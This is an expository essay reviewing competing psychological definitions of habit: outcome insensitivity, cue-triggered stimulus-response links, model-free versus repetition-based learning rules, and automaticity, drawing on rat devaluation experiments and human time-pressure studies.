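Neal and colleagues concluded that people with strong habits ate as much stale popcorn as fresh in the cinema, about 63% of the box. But the estimate was that they ate 9.7 percentage points less when the popcorn was stale (standard error 6.9), with a 95% confidence interval from about 23 points less to 4 points more. If the true drop was about 23 points, people with strong habits were as choosy in the cinema as similar people were in the meeting room. There is better evidence in the finding that the influence of habit strength on choosiness depended on where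 people were, because this is a detected difference rather than a failure to find one, though it was only just significant (p = 0.043).

The stale popcorn may not have been very bad, either. On a seven-point scale, people rated it 2.7 on average, but they rated the fresh popcorn only 3.6. Neal and colleagues have a good answer to this, because people with weak habits disliked the stale popcorn no more than people with strong habits did, yet ate much less of it.

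De Houwer suggests instead that people who always have popcorn at the cinema may feel the experience is incomplete without it, and put up with the taste for that reason. If so, they are pursuing a goal, and making the popcorn stale doesn't devalue that goal. This would also explain why they were choosier in the meeting room, where there was no cinema trip to complete.

A second experiment by Neal and colleagues is harder for De Houwer to explain. All the participants were in a cinema, but some had to eat with their non-dominant hand, which disrupts a practised movement. In this group, people with strong habits now ate less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh, although switching hands should not make popcorn any less a part of going to the cinema. He could reply that the awkwardness made people notice the taste. The average difference in liking between fresh and stale popcorn was larger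 with the non-dominant hand, at 1.8 points against 1.1. Still, the simplest explanation is that using the non-dominant hand interrupted something automatic.

### Defining a habit by a missing cause

Some of the causal claims that De Houwer objects to in definitions of habit are easier to test than others. Experimenters can test whether a stimulus triggers a behaviour by presenting the stimulus and taking it away. To test whether a goal is involved, they change what someone wants and see whether her behaviour changes too. If it does, they can be fairly confident that the goal influenced the behaviour. If it doesn't, a goal may still be involved, because they may have made too small a change or tested too few people, or she may have had some other goal.

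Researchers can never rule out every other goal. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, think this counts against the critics, some of whom hold that all human action is goal-directed. However many goals an experimenter excluded, a critic could always think of another, so in practice no evidence could show that a behaviour was a habit.

De Houwer had already accepted a rule that answers this complaint. Anyone who proposes a hidden goal has to be willing to test for it, and if further studies don't support it, researchers should conclude that the behaviour is habitual. The critics followed this rule in their work on the fruit game. They named a goal, changed its value and found that behaviour changed. The goal of a complete cinema experience doesn't yet have that kind of support, and De Houwer says it remains to be seen whether his assumptions about it are right.

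Wood and colleagues also describe direct tests for unconscious goals. In one, hungry participants who had practised choosing carrots kept choosing them when they could have had M&Ms, whatever their implicit attitudes to the two foods. In another, a standard procedure for influencing how loudly people speak without their awareness had no effect on people who habitually spoke loudly in that setting. These experiments make particular unconscious goals less plausible, but they too rely on finding no effect, so it matters how sensitive the measures were and how many people took part.

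Researchers who define habits simply as behaviour that is insensitive to its outcome can avoid much of this. Their definition doesn't mention causes, so discovering a hidden goal can't refute it. They still need enough animals and a devaluation that works. They also have to specify which outcome they mean. Players of the fruit game were insensitive to the value of the fruit but sensitive to the value of the points, so by this definition the same key press was a habit with respect to one outcome and not the other.

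## Should a habit be defined as a response triggered by a cue?

Psychology's older definition of habit begins with what triggers a behaviour, which outcome insensitivity doesn't specify. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood, 2021) says that a habit is classically defined as a mental association between a stimulus and a response, which develops through repeated instrumental learning.

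On this definition, a habit is the link between a cue and a response, and the behaviour is what the link tends to produce. A driver who feels the pull towards her old office but catches herself in time therefore still has the habit. To demonstrate a habit in this sense, an experimenter needs positive evidence that a particular cue controls a particular response. Adams's overtrained rats kept pressing a lever after he devalued their food, which is enough to show a habit if habits are simply behaviour that is insensitive to its outcome. But Turner and Balleine point out that early demonstrations of habit merely assumed that a particular stimulus controlled the response. The rats might have been responding to the sight of the lever, to the chamber as a whole, or to nothing in particular.

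Showing that a cue affects a response does not show that the response is a habit, though, because people and animals also use cues to pursue goals. A woman gets up when her doorbell rings because she expects a visitor. If she knew that children were ringing the bell and running away, she would stay in her chair. If a habit is a response that a cue evokes directly, experimenters have to show that the cue does not work through an expectation like hers, which is harder than showing that the cue has an effect.

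### How a cue can work through the outcome

A cue can prompt a response by bringing its outcome to mind, even if the animal has never made that response in the cue's presence. *Inhibitory associations between S and R in extinction* (Rescorla, 1993) showed this in 16 rats. Each rat learned four responses, each with its own signal. For example, a rat could earn pellets by pressing a lever during a noise or by poking its nose into a hole during a steady light. It could earn sugar solution by pulling a chain during a tone or by pulling a handle during a flashing light.

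Rescorla then turned on the steady light while the rats had access to the lever. They had never pressed the lever in that light, but they pressed it more than during the flashing light, which signalled sugar solution. Psychologists call this transfer. The usual explanation is that the light makes the rat think of pellets, and thinking of pellets prompts any response that has earned them.

The devaluation test can miss this route. Rescorla paired an outcome with lithium chloride and found that a cue for that outcome was still just as good at prompting a new response (*Transfer of instrumental control mediated by a devalued outcome*, 1994). Eder found otherwise in people who had to swallow a bad-tasting drink straight away. In Rescorla's rats, the cue's effect was insensitive to the value of the food, yet the food was still part of the explanation. So a researcher can show that a cue prompts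 a response, and that devaluing the outcome doesn't weaken this effect, without having shown a direct S-R link.

Rescorla's 1993 experiments also give better evidence of learning about a particular cue and a particular response. Before the transfer tests, he stopped rewarding one combination, such as pressing the lever during the noise. During this treatment, the rats' responses during the sounds fell from about nine a minute to about one every two minutes. He then rewarded the lever and the chain with a third food, without any signals, so that the rats were using both again.

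Afterwards, the noise no longer prompted more lever pressing than the tone did. The steady light still prompted pressing, so the rats still connected the lever with pellets. The noise still prompted nose-poking, so they also still connected the noise with pellets. The loss was therefore specific to the combination of noise and lever. In three further experiments, Rescorla found that rats learn not to make a particular response to a particular cue, and he suggested that they form an inhibitory S-R association. This is a link through which the cue holds the response back, whereas a habit needs a link through which the cue evokes it.

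### Colwill's transfer experiment

Ruth Colwill published an experiment in 1994 that Watson and colleagues regard as more direct evidence for S-R links. She trained rats in three stages, and her design depends on which responses earned the same food.

| Stage | Cue | Response | What the response earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light | Nose poke | Food A |
| 1 | Tone | Handle pull | Food A |
| 2 | None | Lever press | Sucrose |
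| 2 | None | Chain pull | Polycose (a carbohydrate solution) |
| 3 | None | Nose poke | Sucrose |
| 3 | None | Handle pull | Polycose |

In the test, Colwill let the rats use the lever and the chain while she presented the light or the tone. The light selectively affected lever pressing, and the tone selectively affected chain pulling. (Watson and colleagues at one point describe the effect as interference, which suggests that the cues reduced these responses. The argument works in either direction.)

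The light and the tone had both signalled food A, so thinking of food A could not have made the rats respond differently to them. The rats had never pressed the lever or pulled the chain during either cue. The cues differed because the rats had poked their noses during the light and pulled the handle during the tone. Watson and colleagues therefore explain the result as a series of associations. The light brings nose-poking to mind, nose-poking brings to mind the sucrose it has since earned, and sucrose is also what the lever produces. The first association, between the light and nose-poking, is an S-R link.

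This experiment is ingenious, but it is odd evidence for habits. Thorndike proposed a link that ended in a movement, so that the cat needn't think about food. In Colwill's rats, the cue seems to have brought a response to mind, which then made them think of its outcome. Her experiment suggests that the rats had formed S-R links, but not that those links controlled anything they did. The light might instead have brought nose-poking to mind through a hierarchical association, in which the cue is linked to the whole relation between a response and its outcome.

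Gámez and Rosas found some similar evidence in people. In *Associations in human instrumental conditioning*, they taught participants to make particular responses to particular cues and then changed the outcome. The participants kept giving the response they had learned for each cue, although none of the responses was appropriate for the new outcome. The researchers took this as evidence of S-R associations, but a sceptic could say that participants with no appropriate response may as well give the familiar one. Watson and colleagues say that, beyond these studies, direct evidence for S-R links remains largely elusive.

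### Two cues, two levers and one kind of pellet

Turner and Balleine wanted to find cue control in behaviour that was also insensitive to devaluation. Earlier experimenters had trouble getting both in a task with two responses. They usually had each response earn a different food, and rats trained this way tend to stay goal-directed even after a lot of practice. Watson and colleagues suggest that one reason is that, with two levers and no signals, the rat links the same chamber to both responses, so neither S-R link is distinctive, while the two foods make the R-O associations easy to tell apart.

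Turner and Balleine therefore gave each lever its own signal but used the same sucrose pellets as the reward for both. In their first experiment, pressing one lever earned pellets during a background noise with a steady light, and pressing the other earned them during a clicking sound with a flashing light. In each of six sessions, the rats received each signal six times in a varying order. Both levers stayed available throughout, but pressing the wrong one, or either one between signals, earned nothing.

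In the extinction test, an aversion to the pellets did not detectably change how much the rats pressed or how they divided their presses between the levers (p > .40). But both groups of ten pressed the lever that matched the signal much more than the other (F = 194.3, p < .001).

This helps to rule out confusion about the task, since a confused rat would have had no reason to favour the matching lever. The pellets could not have guided the choice either, since both levers and both signals were connected with them in the same way. The rats with the aversion also favoured the matching lever in the rewarded test, though less strongly than the controls. Their press rates on the two levers differed by 3.4 on average, compared with 7.0 for the controls.

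The second experiment used 23 rats and began in the same way. For the last three training sessions, pressing one lever still produced rewards whenever its signal was presented, while pressing the other produced rewards during only half the presentations of its signal. Turner and Balleine also capped the rewards during the reliable signal at eight pellets per presentation, so that one lever wouldn't produce far more than the other.

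| Extinction test, second experiment | Reliable signal | Half-rewarded signal |
|---|---|---|
| Did rats favour the matching lever? | Yes, strongly (F = 68.8, p < .001) | Yes, less strongly (F = 6.5, p = .018) |
| Did the aversion reduce pressing on the matching lever? | No effect detected (p > .10) | Yes (p = .010) |

During the half-rewarded signal, rats with the aversion pressed the matching lever less than the controls did, so their pressing was goal-directed. Turner and Balleine suggest that the unreliable signal led the rats to use more information about the outcome, or that the unrewarded presentations made them pay more attention to the effects of pressing. Bouton's laboratory had already found the same pattern with a single lever. The new result is that the same rat can apparently press one lever out of habit and another for a goal in the same session.

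The same result shows why cue control cannot define habits by itself. During the half-rewarded signal, the rats still chose the lever that went with the signal, but their response depended on how much they valued what it produced. Turner and Balleine therefore count a response as habitual only if it is both insensitive to devaluation and specific to its cue.

Turner and Balleine's criterion therefore still depends partly on failing to find an effect. Each group had ten rats, and in the earlier worked example, groups of that size would miss a large effect about six times in ten. They also analysed the two signals in the second experiment separately, so they did not directly test whether the aversion had a larger effect during one signal than during the other.

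They acknowledge another problem, which is that the rats may not have been working for the pellets' taste. Lithium makes pellets taste unpleasant, but a hungry rat might press because pellets relieve hunger. If so, the researchers would have devalued the wrong feature, and pressing that looked habitual could have been goal-directed. De Houwer raised the same worry about the fruit game, but it is harder to settle here because researchers can't ask rats what they like about the pellets.

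Even so, cues and insensitivity seem to be connected in the way the S-R theory predicts. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats waited for a lever to slide into the chamber and then pressed it five times for a reward. The lever's arrival signaled that a reward was available. According to Watson and colleagues, rats trained with such a signal developed habits, while rats given the same amount of training without one remained goal-directed. If insensitivity came only from confusion or a weak aversion, it would be surprising if a clear signal increased it.

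### Should the definition mention S-R links?

De Houwer thinks researchers should remove S-R theory from the definition of habit, because a definition should say what needs explaining and an S-R link is an explanation. Suppose researchers notice that people do certain things in familiar surroundings regardless of what they want at the time, and define these actions as the products of S-R links. They have then assumed an explanation before doing any research. If they are wrong about the links, it is no longer clear what their experiments were about.

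He also argues that if "S-R link" just means whatever lets a cue evoke a response without a goal, mentioning it adds nothing to the statement that a cue evokes the response. If it means something more specific, such as a connection that grows gradually with repetition and reward, researchers have to show that this hidden mechanism produced a behaviour before they can call it a habit. Indirect measures of S-R links exist, some based on how quickly people recognise words, but researchers first have to establish that they do measure S-R links.

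Other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. De Houwer's main example comes from the psychologist Gordon Logan, who proposed in 1988 that automatic behaviour can come from memories of individual occasions. On the S-R account, a man who drops his keys in a bowl whenever he comes home slightly strengthens a single link between the hall and the movement each evening. On Logan's account, he forms a separate memory each time. Walking into the hall then automatically brings back memories of similar evenings, and because those memories include dropping the keys, he may do it again without thinking about why.

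Both accounts describe a response that a familiar cue triggers automatically, but they lead researchers to different questions. If retrieval depends on memories of individual occasions, a recent occasion should count for more than an old one, and what someone did last time might matter more than what they have usually done. These memories can also contain instructions, which might explain why people sometimes respond automatically after only receiving an instruction, with no practice that could have built up a link.

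De Houwer mentions predictive coding as another possibility. On this view, the brain constantly builds models of the world and uses them to select behaviour. A habit could then be behaviour guided by a simple model that leaves out the person's higher goals.

Some evidence suggests that recency matters. Melnikoff and colleagues describe a colour-sorting study by Giesen and others, in which how recently participants had last met a stimulus predicted their responses better than how often they had responded to it, although S-R learning and memories of particular occasions each contributed independently. Melnikoff and colleagues doubt that recency can explain the usual findings about habits, because experimenters who compare weak and strong habits normally vary the amount of practice while keeping recency the same. That is a good reason to think that practice matters, but it isn't strong evidence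 against Logan's account, since a cue with many memories attached to it should also be more likely to retrieve one of them.

Watson and colleagues defend stimulus-response (S-R) associations against De Houwer, whom they read as proposing that apparent habits are actions aimed at goals the experimenter has missed. They reply with their example of the driver who ends up at work on a Saturday. If someone says that she was confused and selected the wrong goal-directed action, they ask why she selected that one. The answer would surely have to mention the familiar car or road, so the surroundings would still partly explain what she did. They think S-R links are a parsimonious explanation of what people do when goal-directed control can't dominate.

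This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks that all behaviour is goal-directed, but De Houwer's paper doesn't depend on that view. Melnikoff and colleagues also read him as advocating a single system in which goals always come between the environment and behaviour, but he says that researchers may have good reasons to study behaviour that stimuli drive without goals. He firmly recommends only that they stop building a theory of the mechanism into the definition of habit.

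The evidence from rats doesn't conflict with that recommendation. Colwill's light might have brought nose-poking to mind through a link that had grown stronger over many trials, or by retrieving memories of poking in the light. Turner and Balleine's signals could have worked in either way too. These experiments support some stored connection between a cue and a response, but don't show what form it takes. Chemists had to find out what acid molecules do before they could define acids that way, and habit researchers haven't yet made the equivalent discovery about habits.

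Following De Houwer's advice means dropping the theory, keeping the evidence, and defining a habit more modestly as a response that a cue triggers because of past repetition and without any expectation of the outcome. Critics of outcome insensitivity wanted to define habits by a property they have. Being triggered by a cue is such a property, but this definition also relies on something habits lack, an expectation of the outcome.

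### A stored value or only a response?

Computational theories of habit differ on why a cue would trigger a response without any expectation of a particular outcome. It might do so because the animal has stored how rewarding the response has been in the past, or simply because the animal has made the response so often.

Model-free learning, a method from computer science that engineers also use to train AI systems, stores past payoffs. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, describe a theory that identifies it with the habitual process, though they argue for a different one. A model-free learner keeps a value, V, for each response in each situation. In the simplest version, it changes V after every response by a fraction of the difference between the reward it received, r, and the value it had stored:

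V ← V + α(r − V)

The learning rate, α, determines how far each new reward moves the stored value, V. V might be high because a response has earned pellets or because it has earned sugar solution, but the learner doesn't record which. If the pellets become disgusting in a different setting, V doesn't change, so the learner keeps pressing.

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed in 2019 that habits don't involve values at all. In their theory, a habit has a strength, H, which grows whenever the animal makes the response in that situation:

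H ← H + α(1 − H)

Each repetition closes a fixed fraction of the gap between H and its maximum of 1. The rule has no reward term, so H grows by the same amount whatever the response earns. If H starts at zero, it equals 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ after n repetitions. With a learning rate α of 0.1, twenty repetitions bring it to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88.

The table compares the two rules for an imaginary rat, with a learning rate of 0.1 for both. V and H start at zero, and a good pellet is worth 1. Each of the last three rows continues from the end of the first row, after the rat has pressed 20 times for good pellets.

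| What happens to the rat | Stored value V | Habit strength H |
|---|---|---|
| 20 presses, each earning a good pellet | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 20 presses, each earning a poor pellet worth 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| Good pellets, then an aversion acquired away from the lever | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Good pellets, then 10 presses that earn nothing | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| Good pellets, then an aversion and 6 presses for pellets worth −1 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

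The third row is the start of a devaluation test. Neither number has changed, so both theories predict insensitivity, and an ordinary devaluation experiment can't distinguish between them. Their predictions diverge as the rat keeps pressing. The stored value falls as the rat learns that pressing no longer brings a reward, or that it produces something nasty, whereas the habit gets stronger with every press.

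If the repetition rule alone controlled behaviour, a rat would keep pressing forever for pellets it hates. Turner and Balleine's rewarded test showed that real rats don't do this. Miller and his colleagues therefore add a goal-directed process and an arbitrator that shifts control between the habitual and goal-directed processes. Goal-directed control also explains why most habits begin as useful behaviour. The rat first repeats the press because it wants pellets, and the repetition then builds the habit.

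In Turner and Balleine's extinction test, the rats pressed most during the first presentation of a signal and then kept up a steady rate over the next seven, although their presses earned nothing. A habit that stores no value might produce this pattern. But the rats had trained on an irregular schedule, on which most presses earn nothing, so a stored value might also have fallen slowly. Turner and Balleine say they would need to compare these rats with goal-directed ones before attributing the persistence to habit.

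The evidence for stored values comes largely from studies of people. Hackel and colleagues, whose work Melnikoff and colleagues summarise, studied how participants chose whom to interact with. Participants more often chose partners who had rewarded them more in the past, regardless of what they now knew about those partners' value. This looks like a social habit, and Hackel and colleagues argue that model-free learning contributes to behaviour that people commonly consider habitual.

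Researchers have mostly tested model-free learning with tasks in which participants make choices in two stages and the better choice keeps changing. These tasks are useful for finding out whether people keep track of payoffs, but they seem poorly suited to finding habits that depend on repetition, because participants have little chance to repeat the same response to the same cue for long. Researchers who study S-R habits normally keep the rewards stable, so the two groups have been studying rather different behaviour.

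Model-free learning and model-based control, in which a person predicts and evaluates the outcomes of her options when choosing, seem to use largely overlapping brain areas. Miller and his colleagues also conclude from this overlap that both belong to the value-driven, largely goal-directed side of behaviour, and that neither captures a process in which the environment elicits a response without any evaluation. The overlap is some evidence for this, but one brain area can take part in more than one process.

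Watson and colleagues reviewed the repetition theory in 2022 and said that it lacked direct experimental support. The arbitrator makes the theory harder to test, because it lets the theory explain either result of long practice. A habit can be explained by growth in H, and the absence of one by the arbitrator leaving goal-directed control in charge. The theory can therefore account for the many failures to produce habits by overtraining, but neither result gives it much support.

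A better experiment would separate how often someone has made a response from how well it has paid. An experimenter could tell a woman which key to press whenever a blue square appears. She would press the right-hand key on 20 trials, earning 20 pence each time, and the left-hand key on 5 trials, earning £1 each time. With the same learning rate, and counting £1 as 1, her stored values would be 0.18 for the right-hand key and 0.41 for the left. If each press strengthens only its own key's habit, the habit strengths would be 0.88 for the right and 0.41 for the left. The blue square would then appear again, and she would have to choose a key too quickly to think about the money. She should press left if the square triggers the response that has paid best, and right if it triggers the response she has made most often.

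## Should a habit be defined as automatic behaviour?

Health psychologists study behaviours such as flossing, snacking and wearing a seat belt, which are hard to put through a devaluation test. An experimenter can put a rat off its pellets in three days but can't make a person stop wanting healthy teeth, and it would be wrong to try. People also floss for several reasons at once, and the main benefit comes years later. Researchers in this field therefore tend to ask how a behaviour starts, and many define a habit as behaviour that has become automatic through repetition.

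The psychologist Benjamin Gardner argues that automaticity, rather than frequency, is the essence of a habit. He objects that the everyday definition of a habit, as something a person does often, only tells us that people frequently do what they frequently do. Automaticity could explain why they do it, because familiar surroundings prompt the behaviour before they decide to act. Rare behaviour can also be automatic. A woman may automatically say "amen" at the end of every public prayer she hears, whether she goes to church every week or only at Christmas.

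On this view, a habit can survive for years without producing any behaviour. William James retold a story about a practical joker who shouted "Attention!" at a discharged soldier carrying his dinner home. The soldier's hands dropped to his sides, and his dinner landed in the gutter.

Researchers usually measure automaticity by asking people how much they agree with statements about a behaviour, such as that they do it without thinking or start it before they realise. Gardner and his colleagues built a short scale from four such statements and left out an older questionnaire's questions about frequency.

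Gardner, Rebar and colleagues (2024), in *What is habit and how can it be used*, define a habit as a process in which a cue automatically triggers an impulse to act, because the person has consistently acted that way in the presence of the cue. Someone who always checks her phone when it buzzes feels an impulse to reach for it. If nothing opposes the impulse, she reaches for the phone, which is habitual behaviour. If she is trying to use her phone less, her intention may produce a stronger opposing impulse, so that she has the habit but doesn't act on it. Other psychologists think the impulse is an unnecessary step between the cue and the response. Gardner and colleagues keep it for practical reasons, since weakening the link between the cue and the impulse is a different way of changing behaviour from helping someone resist the impulse.

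Gardner and colleagues also distinguish starting a behaviour automatically from carrying it out automatically. For example, one man might decide to have a shower and then wash in his usual order without thinking. Another might get into the shower without thinking when he wakes up, but pay attention while he washes. Gardner and colleagues call both showers habitual, although different parts of them are automatic.

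### Automatic in what way?

Psychologists once treated automaticity as a single property. According to *Deliberation and Automaticity in Habitual Acts* (Douskos, 2018), an influential approach by Moors and De Houwer divides it into features, which combine differently in different kinds of automatic behaviour. The table lists five common features, each with an invented example of a practised behaviour that lacks it.

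| Feature | Meaning | Practised behaviour without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | It takes little time | A man dawdles home by his usual route while thinking about work |
| Efficient | It needs little attention or effort | A tennis player returns a serve in an instant, but couldn't do sums at the same time |
| Unintended | It starts without a decision | A pianist decides to play a scale, and her fingers do the rest |
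| Hard to control | The person can't easily stop or change it | A woman reaches for a light switch without thinking, but stops when she sees a warning note |
| Outside awareness | The person doesn't notice it | A man watches himself light the cigarette he had meant to refuse |

An action can have some of these features without the others because they concern different aspects of it. The pianist starts to play because she intends to, but playing takes her little effort because she has practised for years. Practice may make an action faster without making it harder to stop. In a preprint, *Two facets of automaticity*, Gera, Camerer and O'Doherty report that how automatically people carry out an action can differ from how automatically they select it.

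Anyone who defines habits as automatic behaviour therefore has to say which features count. If all five are required, the man dawdling home doesn't have a habit, but if any one is enough, almost everything people do well is a habit. Du, Krakauer and Haith conclude in their 2022 review, *The relationship between habits and motor skills in humans*, that no single feature is a satisfactory mark of automaticity, since behaviour that seems automatic doesn't always have all of them.

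Defining habits as automatic behaviour also covers too much. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* mentions priming and Pavlovian conditioning as automatic processes that differ from habits. A dog that salivates when it hears a bell is reacting automatically, but it hasn't formed a habit in the relevant sense. Gardner avoids this problem by requiring the automaticity to come from repeating a behaviour in the presence of a cue. This makes his definition close to the modest version of the cue definition, with "automatically" in place of "without any expectation of the outcome".

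Like the cue definition, a definition based on automaticity relies partly on what habits lack, since "unintended", "hard to control" and "outside awareness" are all negative descriptions. Speed and efficiency are easier to measure directly, but we would also expect them from a skilled person pursuing a goal.

### Automatic behaviour with a purpose

A woman who cycles everywhere may think of her bicycle as soon as she decides to go into town. She doesn't compare it with the bus, so her choice of transport is automatic. But seeing her bicycle wouldn't make her go out if she didn't want to go anywhere. Psychologists call this goal-dependent automaticity, because the automatic process starts only when a goal is active.

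*Associations do not energize behavior* cites studies by Aarts and Dijksterhuis in which habitual behaviour was automatic in this way. On their account, forming an intention automatically brings to mind the usual way of fulfilling it. If this is right, a behaviour can score highly on Gardner's scale and still stop when the person no longer wants its outcome, in which case the devaluation test would classify it as goal-directed.

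Wood and colleagues avoid this by counting behaviour as habitual only if context cues trigger it directly, without first activating a goal. They accept that habits can serve goals. A driver's habit of fastening her seat belt keeps her safe, and she may have formed it for that reason, but getting into the car can trigger it without activating the goal of safety, even unconsciously.

A goal usually allows several ways of reaching it, whereas a habit brings one particular response to mind. Someone looking for comfort food, for example, might choose pizza, fried chicken or pie. In one experiment, researchers showed frequent runners the names of places where they usually ran, too briefly for them to notice. The runners were then quicker to recognise words such as "jogging". Showing them their own goals for running had no such effect, though it did affect occasional runners.

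This is good evidence that places can make a regular runner think of running without the goals she names playing a part, but it doesn't show that the thought alone makes her run. Some other evidence concerns what people do. In a study of students transferring to a new university, those who could exercise in a similar setting, such as another indoor track, kept up their exercise habits whatever their intentions. Those whose setting changed kept exercising only if they strongly intended to. In the experiment with carrots and M&Ms, people with extensive practice chose carrots more often when the abstract image from their training was on the screen, and it is hard to see why an abstract image would change what they wanted to eat.

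*Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits*, a commentary on this work, argues that Wood and colleagues dismissed goal-directed explanations too easily. The carrot experiment counters the suggestion that the image changed people's tastes, but the image might still have reminded them what they were supposed to choose. An experimenter could test this by changing the instructions or the reward for choosing carrots.

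Wood and colleagues can exclude the cyclist by requiring direct cueing, but a questionnaire can't test for it. The cyclist would truthfully agree that she gets on her bicycle without thinking. Researchers would still need something like the devaluation test, with all its difficulties, to find out whether a goal was involved.

### Habits that people prepare but do not carry out

Even a direct link between a cue and a response might not produce behaviour. In *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, Hardwick and three colleagues (2019) proposed that a habit makes a person prepare a response but doesn't necessarily make her start it. If she has enough time, she can replace it with a better one before she moves.

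They tested this on 22 people, who learned to press a different key for each of four unfamiliar symbols. Each participant practised one set of symbols for four days, with 1,000 trials a day, and a different set only until they could respond accurately. Half did the four-day practice first. The researchers then swapped the correct keys for two of the four symbols.

With no time limit, participants needed about 40 trials to learn the new arrangement after either amount of practice, so 4,000 trials of practice seemed to have left them as flexible as before. The researchers then controlled how long participants had to prepare. Participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The symbol could appear at any point from 1,200 milliseconds before the fourth tone to the moment it sounded.

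When participants had less than about 300 milliseconds to prepare, they could only guess, and chose each key about a quarter of the time. After four days of practice, participants who had roughly 300 to 600 milliseconds often pressed the old key for the swapped symbols. With longer to prepare, they mostly pressed the new one. After brief training, old responses did not rise in this way. In the first 300 milliseconds after participants became able to respond accurately, they made the old response 25 percentage points more often after long practice than after brief practice (95% confidence interval 20 to 30 points).

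The researchers explained this with a model in which the old response becomes ready first and the new one then replaces it. A person makes the old response if she has to move between those two moments. Leaving guesses aside, the probability that she does so at time t is

P(old response) = P(old response ready by t) × P(new response not ready by t).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old response takes 400 milliseconds to prepare on average and the new one 550, with standard deviations of 50 and 100. After 450 milliseconds, there is an 84% chance that the old response is ready and an 84% chance that the new one isn't, so the person makes the old response about 71% of the time. After 700 milliseconds, she makes it only about 7% of the time. The habit is the same in both cases, but at 700 milliseconds she has had longer to correct it.

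In the model, frequent slips also need not mean a stronger habit. If more practice reduced the average time for the old response to 350 milliseconds, the person would make it about 82% of the time at 450 milliseconds, even if the new response took as long as before. Hardwick and his colleagues trained another 14 people for 20 days, a total of 20,000 trials, and found that old responses became more common under time pressure. The model from the four-day experiment closely predicted this increase when they made the old response faster and changed nothing else.

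After brief practice, a model without habitual preparation explained the data better than one with it for 21 of 22 participants. The model with habitual preparation did better for 17 of 22 after four days of practice, and for all 14 after 20 days. So most people probably acquired something during practice that did not show in their performance when they had no time limit.

This could explain why some attempts to produce habits by overtraining failed. In De Wit and colleagues' experiments, participants had to hold back a practised response, and they may have prepared the response but not started it. But researchers shouldn't assume that a habit is hidden whenever they fail to observe one. They need to show, as Hardwick and his colleagues did, that the old response appears when people have less time to replace it.

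Giving people less time to respond doesn't always reveal their habits. *Does Time Pressure Reveal Habits*, a preprint comparing two kinds of task, also found that after the keys had changed, people mostly gave their old responses if they had only 200 to 500 milliseconds to prepare. But when the experimenters devalued an outcome, habitual responses became more common when people had longer to prepare. This may be because people in a hurry tend to hold back from pressing anything, which hides their habits.

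Forcing people to respond to a tone is also unlike most of life. In a preprint, *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, Oh and Collins (2025) let participants correct themselves. They used keys to move a figure through a simple maze in three steps, practising for either 200 or 600 trials. The correct keys for two of the maze's four arms then swapped whenever the figure was a different colour. In the test, participants had three seconds on each trial and could press more than once at the final step. In the most fully reported version, with 92 people, longer training biased early errors towards the more practised arrangement. The difference between the groups largely disappeared after about two seconds. The effect was less reliable when the researchers removed features meant to make people relax their control, so it may not appear in every task.

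These experiments support Gardner's distinction between having a habit and acting on it. They also suggest that whether a response is "hard to control" depends on how much time people have, since those who can't avoid the old key at 450 milliseconds can usually avoid it at 900. But they don't settle whether the response was independent of goals. As in the ice-cream task, someone in a hurry may be acting on outdated information, so a fast, automatic press of the old key could still be an attempt to get the answer right.

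### Habit and skill

Practice also produces skills, which makes it harder to define habits by what practice does to behaviour. Someone who drives the same route to work every morning has a habit of taking that route and the skill of driving. Du and colleagues suggest that a motor skill is an acquired ability to achieve a goal in a task that depends on movement. A skilled footballer quickly chooses a good pass and kicks the ball accurately. We judge skill by success, but someone can have a habit of doing something badly or doing something that achieves nothing.

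Skills also need flexibility. A good musician can play the same piece at different speeds, and a good driver slows down on ice. If being automatic makes behaviour harder to change, it seems odd that skilled performance becomes automatic with practice.

Du and colleagues resolve this by asking which part of the behaviour has become automatic. When a driver sees a red light, she forms the goal of stopping and then presses the brake. The light may automatically trigger the goal while she still chooses how to stop, or she may decide to stop and then press the brake without thinking. Most behaviour involves many more steps, and any of them could become automatic while the others stay flexible. The footballer may think creatively about where to pass but always kick with the same foot.

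They conclude that habit and automaticity are equivalent if both terms describe these steps ("intermediate computations") rather than whole behaviours. This makes sense of Gardner's two showers, and of the cyclist, who decides to travel but doesn't decide how. It would also explain why researchers disagree about whether drinking coffee at one's desk is a habit. Sitting down to write might directly prompt someone to drink coffee, or it might make him anxious, so that he looks for a way to calm down and chooses coffee. In the second case, a habit gives him the goal of calming down, which he could also pursue by going for a walk.

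The proposal is helpful, but it relies on a familiar idea. Du and colleagues connect automaticity with habit because, in both, a person finds it hard to change what she does when circumstances or instructions change. Outcome insensitivity is one kind of this inflexibility. They apply the idea to a step within a behaviour rather than to the whole behaviour, and they no longer require a reward, so researchers can test for it by changing instructions as well as by devaluing food.

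The data from Hardwick and his colleagues give some reason to distinguish habit from skill. Participants' speed and accuracy improved gradually over 20 days, but a model in which people either always prepared the old response or never did could account for the data without assuming that habits also grew gradually stronger. Such a model would provide the clear threshold that questionnaires lack. However, the researchers found it difficult to tell this model apart from one in which people prepare the old response on only some trials, so the threshold may not be real.

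Researchers also disagree about whether habit and automaticity are equivalent. Du and Haith's 2022 review with Krakauer treated them as equivalent, but in 2023 Du and Haith released a preprint titled *Habits are not automatic*. A reply to reviewers published with *Action-sequence learning, habits and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder* cites the preprint as an example of research that emphasises how intentional and goal-directed habits can be.

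### Can someone deliberate and still act from habit?

Douskos thinks an act can be habitual even if the person deliberates about whether to do it, although the absence of deliberation is the most widely accepted feature of automaticity. He starts from the idea that a person has a habit only if she tends to do something in certain circumstances, has done it often enough in those circumstances before, and has the tendency because of that repetition. He asks why psychologists should also require her to act without deliberating.

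He imagines John, who has played tennis every Sunday for years and normally just sets off for the club. One Sunday, a friend invites him to a birthday party, and he chooses tennis after weighing the two. Matt has no such habit, but he is invited to play tennis and chooses it after considering everything else he could do. If deliberation meant that an act couldn't be habitual, John's choice would be no more habitual than Matt's. Yet John's habit helps to explain his choice, because it led him to consider tennis and kept him from considering other good options, such as visiting a museum.

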